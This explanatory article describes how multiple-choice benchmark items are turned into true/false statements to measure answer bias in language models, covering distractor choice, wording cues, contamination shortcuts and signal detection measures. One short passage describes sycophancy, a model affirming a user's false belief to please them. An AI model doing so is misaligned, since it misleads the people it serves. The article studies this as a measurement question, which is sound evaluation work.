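# Converting multiple-choice benchmark items into true and false statements to measure answer bias in language models

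## What the conversion is and why benchmark designers use it

Chatbots run on language models, which are computer programs that have learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. Researchers test what a model knows with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks copy the format of school and licensing exams. MMLU, one of the most widely used, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level.

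A whole multiple-choice question is an item. The question text is its stem, the correct option its key, and the wrong options its distractors. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, illustrate their work with an item about as plain as they come. The stem is a question about the capital of Japan, and the options are London, Tokyo, Washington and Beijing. Joining the stem to each option in turn gives four statements:

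- The capital of Japan is Tokyo. (true form)
- The capital of Japan is London. (false form)
- The capital of Japan is Washington. (false form)
- The capital of Japan is Beijing. (false form)

In a four-option item, the correct answer becomes a true statement and each wrong answer becomes a false one. The model receives each statement separately and answers "true" or "false" (in some studies, "yes" or "no"). *Stress Testing Generalization* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the true statement and one randomly chosen false statement, and counts the item as right only if the model judges both correctly. Some items are harder to convert, and *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) uses only MMLU items with a blank to fill or a sentence to complete.

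The true-false gap is accuracy on true forms minus accuracy on false forms. A model that gets 90% of the true forms right and 60% of the false forms right has a gap of +30 points. The model may lean towards answering "true" whatever the statement, or the false statements may be harder to judge.

### Choosing and judging

Answer bias affects picking the best of four options differently from judging a single statement, though both seem to test the same knowledge. Suppose a model has some amount of evidence for or against each option, written as a positive or negative number. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks the option with the highest number. With a single statement, it has no other options to compare, so it needs a threshold, such as answering "true" above zero and "false" below it.

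| Option | Evidence | Raised by 1 | Lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Beijing | −0.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| London | −1.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Washington | −2 | −1 | −5 |

Based on the evidence alone, the model chooses Tokyo and judges all four statements correctly. If a general readiness to answer "true" adds one point to every option, Tokyo still ranks first, so the multiple-choice answer doesn't change, but Beijing now passes the threshold for "true" and the model accepts a false statement. If a general reluctance to answer "true" instead subtracts three points from every option, the model still chooses Tokyo but rejects all four statements, which gives it a perfect score on the false statements and zero on the true one.

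Let *e* be the evidence for an option and *b* the leaning. Choosing means finding the option with the largest *e* + *b*, and *b* doesn't affect the result because it is the same for every option. Judging means checking whether *e* + *b* is above zero, so *b* can change the answer.

Psychologists knew about this contrast long before language models existed. In food research, *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* describes a taster who gets one sample at a time and has to name which of two similar foods it is. The answer depends on how well the taster's senses distinguish the two foods and on which sensations the taster is willing to count as one or the other. Choosing among several stimuli has its own weakness. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* points out that people who see several stimuli together can favour a position, such as the first. That preference affects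 the options unequally, so it does not cancel out.

Models that take both images and text have shown something close to the cancellation in the table. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, built a three-option benchmark partly because the format "avoids the yes-bias of binary formats". He then gave one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, extra training on questions about colours, counts and parts of objects. On a separate multiple-choice test of where things are in a picture, the model scored 57.6% both before and after the training, averaged over both orders of the options. On true/false statements about pictures, it lost about 3 points and became biased towards "true". The multiple-choice score alone would not have revealed this change, though the comparison is loose because the two tests come from different benchmarks.

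A wrong "yes" is not always evidence of a general bias toward "yes". In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models social norms, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice, along with candidate countries. The models either chose from a list or answered yes or no for each country separately. In the yes-or-no version, Llama 4 Maverick accepted at least one wrong country for 33% of the culture-specific norms, a tendency the researchers say the list had masked. But the benchmark also contains norms that hold everywhere, for which the correct answer is "no" for every country, and no model wrongly accepted a country for more than 1.85% of those. A strong bias toward "yes" regardless of content should have shown up there too, unless the evidence against those countries was overwhelming. The errors therefore seem to depend at least partly on which wrong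 answers look plausible.

### Shortcuts in the option set

One reason designers give for converting items is that a model might use information from the four options, seen side by side, in place of the knowledge under test. To measure this effect, Cao and colleagues deleted the stems from items in six benchmarks and gave 17 open models (models that anyone can download) only the options and an instruction to select the correct answer. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% without the stem and 89.2% with it. On MMLU, almost every model kept more than half of its ordinary score.

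That last finding is weaker evidence for the weaker models, because guessing among four options already earns 25%. LLaMA-2-7B scored only about 43% on the full MMLU items, so guessing alone would have kept more than half of that score. Guessing doesn't explain the result for Qwen2-72B, which scored 48.8% without the stem and about 83% with it. In subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options are mostly numbers or otherwise look alike, all the models fell to near chance without the stem. The study left out chat models because they may refuse a prompt that contains no question.

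A language model can pick the correct option without seeing the question, for example choosing Tokyo from four capitals without knowing which country the question is about. Cao and colleagues attribute most of this to contamination, meaning that the benchmark's items were in the model's training text. Shuffling the options made almost no difference, which rules out a habit of picking one position. Replacing the wrong options with ones from other items cut Qwen2-72B's MMLU score from 48.8% to 35.3%, as one would expect if the model recognised the original set. The researchers also trained LLaMA-2-7B on the items of 15 MMLU subjects. Its score without the question rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, but only from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. This shows that contamination can produce the effect, but it is weaker evidence about how much contamination the released models had.

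If a model has memorized an item's four options as a set, conversion should help because it separates them. It helps less when the cue is in a single option. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, worked with 11,990 items from the exam for Ukrainian judges. He removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone, but GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of the remaining 8,128 right with the question hidden. He found no sign that it was recalling the published exam. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "minor everyday transactions", a phrase from the civil code, and one distractor replaces "minor" with "various", which is not legal language. Converting that distractor into a true-or-false statement would leave the odd word in place.

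Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, found a different kind of shortcut with NonsenseQA, a benchmark of 1,000 items made of random words. Each stem has five to twenty words, each option has one to six, and the researchers chose the "correct" option at random. A model should therefore score 25% by chance, but several of the 13 open models tested scored above 95%.

The prompt gave the model five worked examples with their answers before each test item. The high scores came when the researchers had moved the correct option to the same position in the examples and the test item, so a model could copy the letter from the examples. When the correct options stayed in their original random positions, all the models scored around 25%. NonsenseQA is therefore good evidence that models copy patterns in answer letters, but it provides no evidence about cues in the wording of options. True/false statements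 have no letters to copy, although a run of examples that all end in "true" might plausibly lead a model to answer "true" again.

It is also unclear how much these shortcuts matter in ordinary testing. A model that can answer without the stem may still use the stem when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 questions to detect models that rely on the options alone, and the 12 models they tested did not appear to do so. *BenchMarker* (2026) adds that some success without the stem is fairly harmless, because the model may infer the question from the options and then answer it. However, shortcuts are plentiful in some newer benchmarks. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a classifier given only the options scored 34% on SuperGPQA, where chance is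 10%.

### Rejecting wrong answers

A model can also get an item right by ruling out the distractors or choosing the least incorrect option. Designers who object to this want the model to know which options are false as well as which one is true. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains its true/false version this way.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, estimated how much elimination raises multiple-choice scores. They pooled the options from several questions about the same passage and had the model match each question with its answer. Ruling out three weak distractors helps little in this format, because the pool also contains the options for the other questions. Elimination on the original items mainly helps weaker models. On the reading test QuALITY, Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped only from 95.5% to 92.3% with pooled options, while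 Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 70.4% to 46.7%. The longer list did not cause these drops, because when the researchers filled the pool with answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as it had on the original items.

This makes a gap in accuracy between true and false forms harder to interpret. Suppose a model has learned that London, Washington and Beijing are the capitals of other countries but has learned nothing about Tokyo. It answers the multiple-choice item correctly by elimination. It also correctly rejects all three false forms, but it has little basis for judging the true form. Its accuracy is then higher on false forms than on true ones because it has learned more about the distractors than about the key, not because it has a general tendency to answer "false".

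### Exposing a leaning

The remaining reason is to detect a model that favours one response. *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (2024) tests models on statements built from a database of facts, such as Barack Obama's birthplace. A model could get a high score by answering "true" every time, so the designers added false statements.

Even with false statements included, a biased model's accuracy depends on the ratio of true to false statements. With one true and three false statements per item, a model that always answers "true" scores 25% and one that always answers "false" scores 75%. With one of each, both score 50%. A bias can therefore raise or lower overall accuracy depending on how many distractors the designer kept, so true and false statements need separate scores.

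### Four leanings that can look the same

A model has a yes-bias if it answers "yes" or "true" more often than its own evidence warrants. For example, it might put the chance that Beijing is the capital of Japan at 30% and still answer "true". A model has a no-bias if it answers "no" or "false" more often than its evidence warrants. Both terms describe a pattern in the answers, whatever its cause.

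One possible cause is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever a statement asserts, which survey researchers have long observed in people. A model with this tendency would accept both "The capital of Japan is Beijing" and "The capital of Japan is not Beijing" when given each in a separate conversation.

An answer-word preference is a tendency to favour a particular word, such as "No", regardless of what it means in response to the question. For example, a model might answer "No" to both "Is Tokyo the capital of Japan?" and "Is it false that Tokyo is the capital of Japan?" The first answer denies the fact and the second affirms it, so the model is not consistently agreeing or disagreeing. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in English, German and Polish, where the models leaned towards "no" whether it signalled agreement or disagreement.

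A model can only be sycophantic if there is a user to please. For example, it might reject the statement about Beijing when it appears alone, but affirm it when a user writes that they have always believed Beijing is the capital and would like to hear that they are right.

On the four plain statements about Japan, an acquiescent model and one that prefers the word "true" could make the same mistakes. So could a model with no answer bias that has wrongly learned that Beijing is Japan's capital. To tell these models apart, researchers have to do more than vary the fact being tested. They can reverse what "yes" and "no" mean, negate the statement, attribute the claim to a user, or look at the probability the model gives each answer.

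## How true and false statements are built from an item

To convert the Japan item, a designer rewrites the stem "What is the capital of Japan?" as "The capital of Japan is" and adds an option at the end. The true statement and the three false ones then differ only in the name of the city. Few exam items convert this easily. A designer has to find a wording that suits hundreds or thousands of stems, choose which wrong answers to use, and drop items whose options are no longer clearly true or false on their own. These choices can widen, shrink or reverse the true-false gap for the same model.

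### Wording the statement

Researchers mostly use one of four templates. With Beijing as the proposed answer, they look like this:

| Template | False form |
|---|---|
| Added question | What is the capital of Japan? Is the answer Beijing? |
| "The answer to … is …" | The answer to What is the capital of Japan is Beijing. |
| Question and answer as a pair | Is this answer true or false for this question? Question: What is the capital of Japan? Answer: Beijing. |
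| Natural sentence | The capital of Japan is Beijing. |

The added question needs no rewriting and is grammatical after any stem that is a real question. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) give the example "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*. Because the original question comes first, the model can work out its own answer and compare it with the proposed one. However, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, noticed that models tended to choose "true" or "false" before solving the problem, so they also tried instructing the models to solve it first.

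Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, put science and medical exam items into the form "The answer to [question] is [answer]". This produces a statement, but it puts a whole question inside another sentence. The result is readable with a six-word stem, but unnatural with a medical stem that describes a patient for a paragraph before asking anything. A model may then fail because it could not parse the claim.

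Chiu and colleagues place the question and the answer side by side and ask whether the answer is true for the question. This avoids the grammatical errors that joining the two into one sentence can cause. It also avoids the phrase "the answer is", which suggests that only one answer exists. Their example asks which utensil Chinese people usually use every day. Chopsticks are the obvious answer, but a spoon is also right for some foods. "The answer is a spoon" sounds wrong in a way that "Chinese people use spoons" doesn't, so the template can change which statements count as true.

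A natural sentence is the easiest to read but the hardest to produce automatically. *Vera* (2023), which describes a model for judging whether everyday statements are plausible, has a separate rule for each kind of stem. If the stem contains a blank or is an unfinished sentence, the option completes it. If there is no question and the task is to choose between claims, each option is already a statement. Only stems phrased as questions need substantial rewriting, and *Vera* uses a separate model for this.

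Such rewriting used to be quite unreliable. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) compares hand-written grammar rules with a trained neural network. The network reproduced the human-written sentence more often, by about 6 points, mainly because the rules could not adjust an answer whose wording didn't fit the question. The rules did better than the network on inputs longer than about 30 words or word pieces. *Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (2022) reports a worse fault. On long or complicated questions, the rewriting model often left the answer out of the statement. This would invalidate a test for answer bias, because the true and false statements would be identical without the answer. When the researchers forced the model to include the answer, it often wrote nonsense, so they instead added the answer to the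 end of any statement that contained less than half of it.

Designers can now use a general-purpose language model to rewrite items as statements. In an example from the *CoverBench* (2024) prompt, the question "What is the population of Europe? Round to the nearest million." and the answer 741,000,000 become "The population of Europe, rounded to the nearest million, is 741,000,000." A fixed template would have left the rounding instruction in the middle of the statement. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite law-school logic items as natural yes-or-no questions, with instructions not to drop conditions beginning with "If" or "Suppose". A model could still rewrite true and false statements differently, for example by adding a qualifier only to the true one. A safer method is to have the model rewrite the stem once, with a blank, and then to put each option into that blank.

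The template also tends to determine which words the model answers with. A model would normally answer "Is the answer Beijing?" with "yes" or "no", and judge a plain statement "true" or "false". If two studies find gaps of different sizes, the difference may come mostly from the wording rather than the facts they test.

### Where the false content comes from

False statements usually come from the item's own distractors. Khurana and colleagues sample one distractor per item, while Chiu and colleagues use all three. Sampling one halves the number of statements to run, but the result for each item then depends on which distractor was sampled, because some are much easier to reject than others.

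"The capital of Japan is Washington" is easy to reject because the only fact a model needs is that Washington is in the United States. "The capital of Japan is Kyoto" is harder, because Kyoto is Japanese and was the capital for about a thousand years. A weak distractor can also hide yes-bias, a general readiness to answer "true". In the earlier table of evidence, this bias made the model accept Beijing but not Washington, so a test with Washington as its only false form would have recorded no error and no yes-bias.

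Researchers can measure how strong a distractor is by running the original multiple-choice item several times and counting how often a model picks each wrong option. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), a study of training models on exam items, does this with eight attempts per item. The researchers then replaced weak distractors in a medical exam with stronger ones. In a sample of 200 responses, the share that reached the right option through faulty reasoning fell from 26% to 11%. That result comes from multiple-choice items, but stronger distractors should have the same effect when used as single statements, since a model can reject an absurd claim for many bad reasons.

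Many questions come without distractors. A language model can write them, but some may be correct answers. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, 222 of 5,000 questions (4.44%) had at least one generated distractor that meant the same as the correct answer, such as thiamine for vitamin B1 or temporal arteritis for giant cell arteritis. The researchers found these with a second prompt that asked whether the two texts were identical in meaning, then generated replacements. If such a distractor were used in a statement labeled false, a model that recognized the synonym would answer "true" and be marked wrong, which would look like a yes-bias.

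In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) have GPT-4o write a wrong answer for the false statement, compare it with the tested model's own answer to the open question, and regenerate it until the two differ. This keeps out false statements that the model would accept only because it believes them.

But the condition has a side effect. Take a model with no answer bias at all. Suppose it knows the key for 70% of the items and, for the remaining 30%, firmly believes one of the three distractors. Its scores then depend on where the false forms come from:

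| False forms | True forms right | False forms right | True-false gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distractor the model believes, where there is one | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| All three distractors, or one at random | 70% | 90% | −20 points |
| Only wrong answers the model does not believe | 70% | 100% | −30 points |

The model rejects the true statement whenever it favours a different answer, and in the bottom row it is never shown the false statement it would accept. An unbiased model therefore appears biased towards "no". Song, Yu and Yoon avoid this problem by sorting the questions by whether the model had the answer right, had it wrong or replied that it did not know, and analysing the groups separately. Without the sorting, the same method would show a gap even for an unbiased model, caused entirely by its wrong answers.

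To make false statements from school arithmetic problems, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a random number of the same number of digits. For puzzles about people and places, they drew another entry from a fixed list of possible answers. These methods are easy to apply and will rarely produce a synonym of the correct answer, but random numbers make weak distractors. If the answer is 18, a model can reject 97 from a rough estimate. The multiple-choice version used for comparison included wrong options only 5% or 20% away from the correct number, so the false statements may have been easier to reject than those options.

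**Negation.** A designer can also make a false statement by negating the true one, without using a wrong answer. The instructions in *NUMINA* (2025) turn "Bob sits next to Alice" into "Bob does not sit next to Alice". This has the advantage of keeping the subject matter the same. But if only the false statements contain "not", a model can score perfectly by answering "false" whenever the word appears and "true" otherwise. Negating false statements as well ("The capital of Japan is not Beijing") produces true statements that contain "not", which removes the cue.

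### Items that convert badly

A multiple-choice item needs only one option that is better than the others, but in a true/false test, the correct answer must be true on its own and every distractor must be false on its own.

"Best answer" stems often fail this test. Suppose an item asks which of Osaka, Kyoto, Nagoya and Sapporo has the most people. The key is Osaka, but "The Japanese city with the most people is Osaka" is false because Tokyo, which was not an option, has more. Conversely, when an item asks for the best first step in treating a patient, the distractors may all be sensible steps, so a statement that recommends one of them is not clearly false. Naming all the options in the statement would fix both cases, but the model would then be comparing options again.

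Designers disagree about which items depend too heavily on their answer options. *Pushback in a Haystack* drops items that ask which answer is "most" likely. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* uses a filter that rejects "best describes" and "best explains" but accepts "What is the most likely diagnosis?", because a doctor could answer that without seeing any options. The filter serves a different purpose, which is to select items to turn into open questions, and these need one right answer and no wrong options. It also rejects "Which of the following is a fruit?" because the open question would have too many right answers. That item is ideal for a true/false test, where it can become "An apple is a fruit."

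Negated stems can reverse the labels. If an item asks which of Osaka, Kyoto, Seoul and Nagoya is *not* a city in Japan, the key is Seoul. A script that drops the "not" but keeps the labels will produce "Seoul is a city in Japan" and mark it true. The designer can keep the negation, so that "Seoul is not a city in Japan" is true and "Osaka is not a city in Japan" is false, or drop it and swap the labels, which gives three true statements and one false one. The second method makes clearer sentences. BYU's *Binary Test Items*, a guide for teachers who write true/false tests, advises against negative wording because it can confuse test takers.

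Options such as "None of the above" and "A and C only" have no meaning without the other options, so designers generally discard the items that contain them, or at least those options.

Options that are partly true are harder to spot. Part of *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a test of industrial knowledge, gives four claims in the stem and asks which set of them is correct. If claims 1, 3 and 4 are correct, a distractor that leaves out a correct claim might read "1 and 3". This option is wrong because it is incomplete, but the statement "Claims 1 and 3 are correct" is true, and the designer has to add "only" to make it false. Other distractors in the benchmark give an incomplete chain of causes, which can also be true as a statement. The BYU guide has the opposite case, a question with one sound part and one unsound part: "Did Jean Piaget make some revolutionary discoveries about child behavior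 during the nineteenth century?" Piaget made the discoveries in the twentieth century. A wrong answer could mean that the model lacks knowledge of the dates or that it overlooked the century in the question.

Items with several correct answers suit the true/false format well if the designer knows about them. Chiu and colleagues had five people from each region check every item and let them mark more than one option. An answer counted as correct if at least four of the five marked it. By that rule, 142 of the 1,696 items had more than one correct answer, and each of those yields more than one true form. Without the check, the extra correct answers would have been wrongly labeled as false forms. The rule still leaves some doubtful cases, because an option that three of the five people marked would presumably count as false.

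### How many false forms to use

If all three distractors are kept, a model that always answers "false" scores 75%, compared with 50% if each item has only one false form. The ratio also affects the scores of less extreme models. A model that gets 60% of the true forms and 90% of the false forms right has an overall accuracy of 75% with equal numbers of each, and 82.5% with three false forms to one true. The true-false gap is −30 points in both cases.

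Yu and colleagues chose near-equal numbers, such as 1,000 statements of each kind from one mathematics benchmark. A designer who wants to keep all three distractors can instead correct the imbalance by weighting. During training, *Vera* divides the penalty for each statement by the number of statements from the same item that share its label, so three false statements together count as much as one true one. The same weighting works for scoring, so that a model that always answers "false" again scores 50%.

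Chiu and colleagues instead give credit for an item only if the model judges all four statements correctly. Random guessing then scores 6.25%, and a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. This is a strict test of knowledge but a poor measure of bias toward either answer, because a wrong "true" and a wrong "false" have the same effect on the score. Measuring that bias requires keeping the judgement on each statement.

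The BYU guide recommends balancing true and false statements for a different reason. People who see a long run of "false" answers start to second-guess themselves. A run can't affect a model that gets each statement in a separate conversation, but the designer should still balance any worked examples in the prompt.

### Cues in the wording

Even when a set of statements is well balanced, a model can sometimes work out the answers without knowing the subject. This problem has occurred twice in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. In its original multiple-choice version, each question had one correct answer and several wrong ones, and some of the wrong answers were paraphrases of each other. One item asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Because these mean the same thing and only one option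 can be correct, a model can rule out both without knowing the song.

In 2025 the designers released a version with two options per question, one correct and one incorrect, and tried to match the two in format and length. Nearly all models did better on the new version, and the designers concluded that models had not been exploiting the old flaw very much. The higher scores are weak evidence for this, because guessing is right 50% of the time with two options and a little over 20% of the time with the original sets.

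The new version removed the clues that came from comparing several wrong options, but not the clues within each answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer in all 790 pairs by six features of its text: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long the words are, and how varied they are. Given only these six numbers and not the question, a simple statistical classifier told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers kept both answers to a question in the same part of the data, so the classifier never trained on one and was tested on the other.

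Most of the signal came from negation. Removing the count of negations lowered accuracy to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowered it by less than one point. The link between negation and truth is partly legitimate, because the benchmark asks about misconceptions and the truthful reply to a misconception is often "No". It is still a problem for a true/false test, because a model that is more likely to accept cautious, negative sentences would do well on these true forms for a reason unrelated to the facts.

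The cues can badly mislead a classifier. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers that used language models to represent text on TruthfulQA, then tested them on 131 new questions that reversed the usual cues, so that the false answers were long, hedged and negative and the true ones were short and blunt. The classifier that used Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer 26.7% of the time, well below chance, compared with 63.4% on 131 questions with naturally written answers. These classifiers had learned from the benchmark's labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how much an ordinary chatbot relies on the same cues.

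The researchers' remedy, Audit-Prune, removes the pairs that contribute most to the pattern. It gives each pair a score:

score = Σ |*w*| × |*d*|

Here *d* is the difference between the true and the false answer on one feature, in units of that feature's usual spread, and *w* is the weight the classifier puts on the feature. The sum includes only the features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. For example, if true answers generally contain more negations, an extra "not" raises a pair's score when it is in the true answer and adds nothing when it is in the false answer. The method removes the pair with the highest score, fits the classifier again and repeats until the classifier is close to chance. It then restores any removed pairs that do no harm.

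This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the six features gave 52.2% accuracy. The ranking of 14 open models stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.915 with the ranking on the full set). But the method can remove only the cues it measures. Namjoo and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a language model trained on the options alone reached 83% on the two-option version, so the options clearly contain cues that the six features miss.

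False content written by a model can be even easier to recognise. Namjoo and colleagues found that in HaluEval QA, a benchmark of accurate and invented answers, the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. For *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, Ermilov (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 505 items from textbooks. Here the pattern was reversed, and the key was the single longest option in over 55% of the items, compared with an expected 25%. "Always" appeared 49 times, only in distractors, and "may" 13 times, only in keys.

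Ermilov lengthened 136 distractors, which brought the figure down to 43.2%. He replaced "always" with words such as "invariably" and "necessarily", though these too appear only in distractors. He also added "may" to 13 distractors, so that "has no effect" became "may have no effect". Adding "may" does little harm in a multiple-choice item but is risky in a true/false statement, because it makes the claim much harder to call false.

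Ermilov argues that the remaining cues help all models equally and so don't affect comparisons between them. That seems optimistic, since some models may be better than others at picking up such cues. Conversion weakens the length cue, because a model that sees one statement can't tell whether it was the longest of four, but it doesn't remove cues such as the word "invariably".

### Checking the statements

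A designer can catch most of these faults before running any model:

1. Read each statement without the stem or the other options, and drop it if it no longer makes sense.
2. Make sure that the option appears in the statement and that the true and false forms of an item differ nowhere else. Look out for small giveaways, such as "an" before an option that starts with a consonant.
3. Check the truth of each statement against a reliable source. Look especially for distractors that are true on their own and for keys that are true only in comparison with the other options.
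4. Compare every generated wrong answer with the key, in case the two are synonyms.
5. Split or drop any statement that makes two claims.
6. Count negations, hedges, absolute words and sentence lengths separately for true and false forms, and see whether a simple classifier can tell the two apart.
7. Have someone who knows the subject read a random sample of what remains.

Ermilov found it useful to require a reason for each answer key in model-written items. When GPT-5.2 couldn't give a coherent reason, the key was often wrong.

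Careful checking removes many items. *Pushback in a Haystack* started with 3,423 fill-in and sentence-completion items from a translated version of MMLU. Removing very long statements left 3,238, and removing items that depended on the other options or asked for the "most" likely answer left 2,541. Only 1,756 remained after the last step, which was to fix capitals and full stops and build the same statements in German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The Hindi speakers on the research team still found the official Hindi translation archaic and in places ungrammatical, so they had a language model translate those items again.

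## How knowledge is separated from a leaning

Two rates summarize a model's answers to a set of statements. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of true forms that the model called true. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of false forms that it called true. Knowledge raises *H* and lowers *F*, which widens the gap between them. A leaning toward "true" raises both rates, and a leaning toward "false" lowers both.

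### Counting the answers

Accuracy on true forms is *H*, and accuracy on false forms is 1 − *F*. Balanced accuracy is their average, and the true-false gap is their difference:

balanced accuracy = ½[*H* + (1 − *F*)]

true-false gap = *H* − (1 − *F*) = *H* + *F* − 1

In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) subtract the number of "no" answers from the number of "yes" answers and divide by the number of questions, regardless of which answers were right. This yes-no index runs from −1, for a model that always answers "no", to +1, for one that always answers "yes".

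On a balanced set, the index equals the gap. With 100 true forms and 100 false forms, the model answers "yes" 100*H* + 100*F* times, so the "yes" answers outnumber the "no" answers by 200*H* + 200*F* − 200. Dividing by the 200 questions gives *H* + *F* − 1, which is the gap. The two measures differ on an unbalanced set. If there are three false forms for every true one, a perfect model answers "no" to 75% of the questions, so its index is −0.5 and its gap is zero.

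They also differ if some replies are unusable, such as "It depends". Suppose a model calls 80 of the 100 true forms true and the other 20 false. Of the 100 false forms, it calls 60 false and 15 true, and it hedges on 25. Counting hedges as errors gives 80% accuracy on true forms and 60% on false forms, a gap of +20 points. Leaving them out gives 80% on both and a gap of zero. The yes-no index over all 200 questions is +0.075. The +20-point gap comes from the model hedging more often on false statements, though it could be mistaken for a yes-bias.

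Counting hedges as errors makes sense when testing how useful a model is, but when measuring a leaning it is safer to leave them out and report how many there were among the true forms and among the false forms. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study in which people judged whether their teammates were human, handles "Not sure" replies in much this way. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, also planned to exclude replies that their software could not read, but it could read them all. Bhatt and Ivanova avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word, which produces an answer to every question, even if the model would have written something else.

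### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is a standard method in psychology for separating knowledge from a leaning. Its name comes from early experiments that asked people whether they had detected a faint signal, such as a quiet tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes its use in many other fields. In research on juries, for example, instructions about the meaning of "reasonable doubt" changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

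The theory uses the evidence and threshold from the earlier example of the four capitals. The amount of evidence varies between statements. "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" may produce a lot, while a true statement about an obscure treaty may produce hardly any. Over many statements, the evidence from true forms makes one bell-shaped curve, and the evidence from false forms makes another that is centered lower on the scale and usually overlaps the first.

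Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between the centres. Both come from *H* and *F*:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

c = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the centre of a normal curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about +1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A negative c means the model leans towards answering "true", and a positive c means it leans towards "false". Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of c's sign.

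The calculation also works backwards. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formulas in this direction, for a memory test in which people say whether they have seen an item before. Here Φ is the reverse of *z* and converts a distance back into a share:

*H* = Φ(d′/2 − c)

*F* = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

These formulas show how a model would answer if it had the same knowledge and no leaning. The table compares three invented models with the same sensitivity.

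| Model | *H* | *F* | Balanced accuracy | True-false gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans to "true" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | +30 points | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| No leaning | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0 | 1.53 | 0 |
| Leans to "false" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.75 | −30 points | 1.53 | +0.51 |

For the model that leans toward "true", *z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *z*(0.40) is −0.25. Their difference, d′, is 1.53, and half their sum with the sign reversed, c, is −0.51. The model that leans toward "false" has the same d′ and the opposite c. Balanced accuracy is 0.75 for both models, so it can't be used to detect that they err in opposite directions.

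*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports two models with similar accuracy but opposite leanings on When2Call, a benchmark that tests how well a model decides when to use an outside tool. Gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini had 0.64. Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

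Balanced accuracy can also make a leaning look like ignorance. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and the other has rates of 0.98 and 0.50. Their balanced accuracies are 84% and 74%, so the second person seems to have a worse memory. But d′ is about 2 for both, which means their memories are about equally good and the second person is much readier to say a face is familiar.

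A leaning alone cannot push d′ below zero. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that a leaning moves the threshold for all cases alike and can't make the evidence stronger for the false ones. If a model accepts false forms more often than true ones, either its evidence is stronger for the false forms or it is confusing the two answers, unless the result is due to chance in a small sample.

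All this assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they are not, d′ changes with the threshold even when knowledge stays the same. Suppose the evidence for false forms is centred on 0 with a spread of 1, and the evidence for true forms is centred on 2 with a spread of 1.6. With the threshold at 0, *H* is 0.89 and *F* is 0.50, so d′ is 1.25. With the threshold at 2, *H* is 0.50 and *F* is 0.02, so d′ is 2.0, and the model that answers "true" less often seems to know more.

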